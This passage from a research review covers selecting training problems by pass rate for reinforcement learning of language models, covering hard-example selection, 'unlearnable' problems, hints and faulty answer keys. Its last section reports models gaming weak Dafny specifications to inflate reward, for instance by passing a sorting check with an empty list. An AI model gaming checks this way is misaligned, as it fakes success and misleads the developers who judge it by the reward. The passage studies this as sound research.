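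Wu and colleagues also found that many problems moved between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000. A pass rate measured before training is therefore a weak reason to discard a problem permanently. The exact gaps are uncertain because the researchers used the same six tests to choose each run's best checkpoint and to report its results. They did give the fixed filter two runs and report the better one.

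### Keeping only the rare successes

*EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the method closest to choice-based filtering. The system samples five attempts at each problem. If all five fail, it samples 20 more at a higher temperature, which makes the output more varied. It computes advantages within the group of 20, then trains only on the successes, discarding over 95% of the extra attempts. It also stores attempts with large advantages and trains on them again later.

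If we ignore the effect of temperature, 20 attempts at a problem with a 1% pass rate include at least one success 18% of the time. If exactly one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 4.4.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, using a model that handles images and text. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 55.2%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO and 49.1% for DAPO. Each training step took 35% longer than with GRPO. When they trained on a broader dataset and tested on four other benchmarks, the average was 55.1%, less than a point above GRPO's 54.2%.

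They also removed parts of the system one at a time. When they kept the failures from the extra attempts, the model improved quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on the test. When they removed the store of past successes, accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. Selecting the successes therefore helped only when the model also trained on them repeatedly, at least for the one model and dataset tested.

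A choice-based filter is more practical here than it is for preference pairs, because a program that checks answers against a correct key is accurate enough even for problems that the model fails 99% of the time. But the program usually checks only the final answer. Suppose a model properly solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and gets the right answer by luck in 2% of its other attempts. Two thirds of its successes are then lucky. On a problem that it properly solves half the time, the same rate of luck accounts for only 2% of successes.

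### The hardest tenth of a dataset

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which problems a developer should choose if the budget covers only a tenth of them. They sampled five attempts at each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and ranked the problems by pass rate. They then trained models with GRPO on different tenths of the problems, using the same number of updates for each. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

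| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

The share of training steps with a mixed group accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains across all models and selections. For Qwen3-4B, that share was 34% on the hardest problems and 4% on the easiest.

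The results are stronger evidence against training on easy problems than for training on the hardest ones, because the hardest tenth beat a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points. Some of the gain may also come from learning the expected answer format, because Qwen3-14B gained 39 points and so must have started at 61% or lower, which is poor for such a model on school maths. Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on a much harder competition, AIME 2025-I. Only the model trained on the hardest tenth beat the untuned model there, by 40% to 33%, a difference of one question out of 15.

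Another comparison started with 1,000 GSM8K problems and kept only those the model had solved less than 25% of the time. Training on these gave three models test accuracies of 84% to 92%, compared with 77% to 85% for training on all 1,000. Discarding the problems the model solved more often therefore helped, or at least did no harm.

These low-scoring problems made up 34% to 41% of the 1,000, so the hardest tenth of the full dataset probably included many that the model had failed all five times. Yet when Qwen3-4B was trained on that tenth, about a third of its groups were mixed. A window that excludes problems with no successes would have discarded many of the problems in that tenth.

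Other researchers get better results from problems of medium difficulty. Pikus and colleagues describe a method by Sun and colleagues that favors these problems during training and reuses recent attempts. The method reached a target level of performance in 25% to 65% less time than ordinary GRPO. Wu and colleagues found that updates were largest at medium difficulty, particularly when the model was uncertain about what to write.

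*QUBRIC* (2026) trains on open-ended requests, grades the responses against written criteria, and keeps requests with a pass rate of 20% to 50%. A harder band of 10% to 30% gave the weakest results overall, but it contained only 3,500 examples, compared with about 8,000. Removing the filter lowered the score on a set of hard prompts by 6.8 points, so the researchers conclude that having a filter matters more than the exact band.

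Training on hard examples worked even less well in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), where a model must identify which object in an image would serve a person's purpose. Training only on examples the model had failed brought no improvement and gave lower accuracy than training on a random sample. The researchers got better results by excluding examples on which every attempt failed and mixing hard, medium and easy ones in a ratio of 1:6:3.

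The conflict arises partly because "hard" depends on the dataset. GSM8K contains school math problems, and the models could often solve even the hardest tenth. In a dataset where the hardest problems have a pass rate of 0.1%, selecting the hardest tenth would pick problems for which fewer than one in a hundred groups contains both correct and incorrect answers.

### Problems that models solve but barely learn

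In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found that models often fail to learn hard problems that they sometimes solve, so mixed groups are not all that matters. They trained three small models on maths problems and called a problem hard if its initial pass rate was below 10%. They set aside the problems that the model never solved during training. The pass rate rose steadily on about half of the remaining hard problems, but it was still below 10% at the end on the other half, which they called "unlearnable".

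Chen and colleagues first tested whether these problems had too few successes. They gave every problem exactly one correct and seven incorrect attempts per update, reusing earlier successes when necessary. The learnable problems improved more slowly, but the unlearnable ones still did not catch up. Neither groups of 64 attempts nor fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model closed the gap, and loosening the limits on each update made no difference.

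GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning in attempts with correct final answers. It gave lower ratings to attempts at unlearnable problems, and the gap widened during training. In one attempt to find the volume of a three-dimensional region, the model treats the region as a flat square, gives the square an area of 256 and divides by 8 without a valid reason. The result, 32, is correct, so GRPO rewards every step of the attempt.

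Chen and colleagues also compared how training on different problems would change the model's weights. Easy problems would change them in similar ways, while the changes for unlearnable problems had little in common with those for other problems or with each other. They think the model represents unlearnable problems badly and that reinforcement learning has trouble fixing this. More pretraining on mathematical text seemed to help, since in models that had it, the changes for hard problems were more similar to those for other problems.

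A reanalysis, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, September 2026), found that the smallest of the three models did improve on the "unlearnable" problems, at about a third of the rate for other hard problems. Over five training runs on 1,023 problems, the average reward per 100 steps rose by 0.04 on the unlearnable problems, 0.11 on the hard but learnable ones and 0.38 on the easy ones.

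Part of the difference in weight changes also came from the measurement, because the typical unlearnable problem had 8 correct attempts to average over and the typical easy one had 65. Easy problems appeared 2.3 times as similar to one another as unlearnable ones, but this ratio fell to 1.5 when Chakma and colleagues used the same number of attempts for each problem. That comparison had to leave out the problems with the fewest successes.

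They confirmed that a shortage of mixed groups doesn't fully explain the slow learning. Unlearnable problems had fewer mixed groups than learnable ones, but 22% of the unlearnable problems had at least as many as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. They had not saved the text of the attempts, so they couldn't test whether flawed reasoning was the cause. They also used shorter attempts than Chen and colleagues, so the reanalysis is not an exact repeat.

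### How many attempts it takes to identify a hard problem

Chakma and colleagues found that the list of unlearnable problems was much less stable than the slow learning. The original method combined several training runs and kept a problem on the list only if the model solved it at least once in every run. Applied to all five new runs, this rule left 74 problems. Requiring a solution in at least one run instead left 228.

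A model may also be able to solve problems on which it has no recorded successes. Chakma and colleagues had excluded 218 problems because the model earned no reward on them during training, but it solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts.

Chance causes most of this instability. A problem with a true pass rate of 10% will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time, which would put it outside *VeriGraph*'s window of 0.1 to 0.8. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) estimates difficulty from five attempts, so a problem with a true pass rate of 20% looks impossible about a third of the time.

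Chakma and colleagues calculated how closely two independent estimates would agree on which problems have a pass rate of 10% or less. They measured agreement as the number of problems that both estimates placed in this group, divided by the number that at least one did.

| Attempts per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | about 0.80 |
| 242 | 0.90 |

An agreement of 0.63 means that two lists of equal length share about 77% of their problems. These figures come from a statistical model fitted to 128 attempts per problem. The researchers tested the model by fixing its predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting new data, and the measured agreement was slightly higher than predicted in both cases. The figure for 242 attempts is extrapolated beyond the data. Other datasets would need different numbers, depending on how many problems lie near the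 cutoff.

An unreliable list may still do little harm to training. Chakma and colleagues compared two filters that removed 5% and 28% of the usable training signal, and the resulting models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to show that the filters were equally good, but it suggests that a developer can tolerate some errors in difficulty estimates, while a researcher who wants to explain why particular problems are hard needs data from many more attempts.

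### Hints and partial solutions

A developer can also keep a hard problem and make it temporarily easier. Chakma and colleagues describe two methods from 2026 that do this. Beliaev's method gives the model the beginning of a solution and lets it finish the rest. The method from Agrawal and colleagues gives the model extra information when its own attempts produce nothing useful.

An example shows why supplying the first steps of a solution might work. Suppose a solution has six steps and the model gets each one right 46% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about 1% of the time, and a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing both successes and failures. If the developer supplies the first three steps, the pass rate rises to 10% and the chance of a mixed group to 57%.

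The model still has to learn the steps the developer supplied, so the hints need to get shorter as the model improves. If the developer instead removes the hint from the prompt before training, the model may pick up unwanted habits even from correct solutions, as in Azarbal's experiment.

Evidence on related kinds of help is mixed. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write similar problems and simpler subproblems for each unlearnable problem, and a second model checked the answers. The small model learned the subproblems more easily than the original learnable problems, but it improved only slightly on the unlearnable ones, probably by memorizing them, since its performance on new problems stopped rising early. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Sun and coauthors in which models given a reward more detailed than right or wrong learned problems they had never solved before training.

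### Wrong answer keys and weak checkers

Some problems have a pass rate of zero because the answer key is wrong or the question is missing information. These faults can be rare in a dataset but common among its hardest problems. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 problems, and the model fails 200 because their answer keys are wrong and another 490 because they are too hard. The faulty problems then make up 2% of the dataset but 29% of the problems the model never solves.

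If an attempt happens to make the same mistake as the answer key, GRPO treats it as a rare success and gives it a large advantage. A method like EFRame would also search for such attempts and train on them repeatedly. Hard-example mining has the same weakness.

*P1-VL* (2026), which trains models on physics olympiad problems with diagrams, repairs some flawed problems instead of deleting them all. A stronger model checks whether each question matches its image and includes all the quantities needed, then rewrites unclear wording. This can save hard problems that a pass-rate window would discard, if the stronger model can detect the fault.

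A weak checker causes the opposite error by accepting bad solutions. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a computer can prove that a program meets its specification. The share of reward the models earned rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but they were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended tasks. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in order without requiring it to contain the original items, so an empty list would pass.

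Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their programs after feedback from the checker. The pass rate then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is a smaller but more believable gain.

A pass-rate filter can make a model more likely to learn loopholes. Suppose the model solves a task properly 0.1% of the time but exploits a loophole in it 10% of the time. Most filters would keep this task because its measured pass rate is about 10%. They would almost always discard a sound task that the model solves 0.1% of the time.
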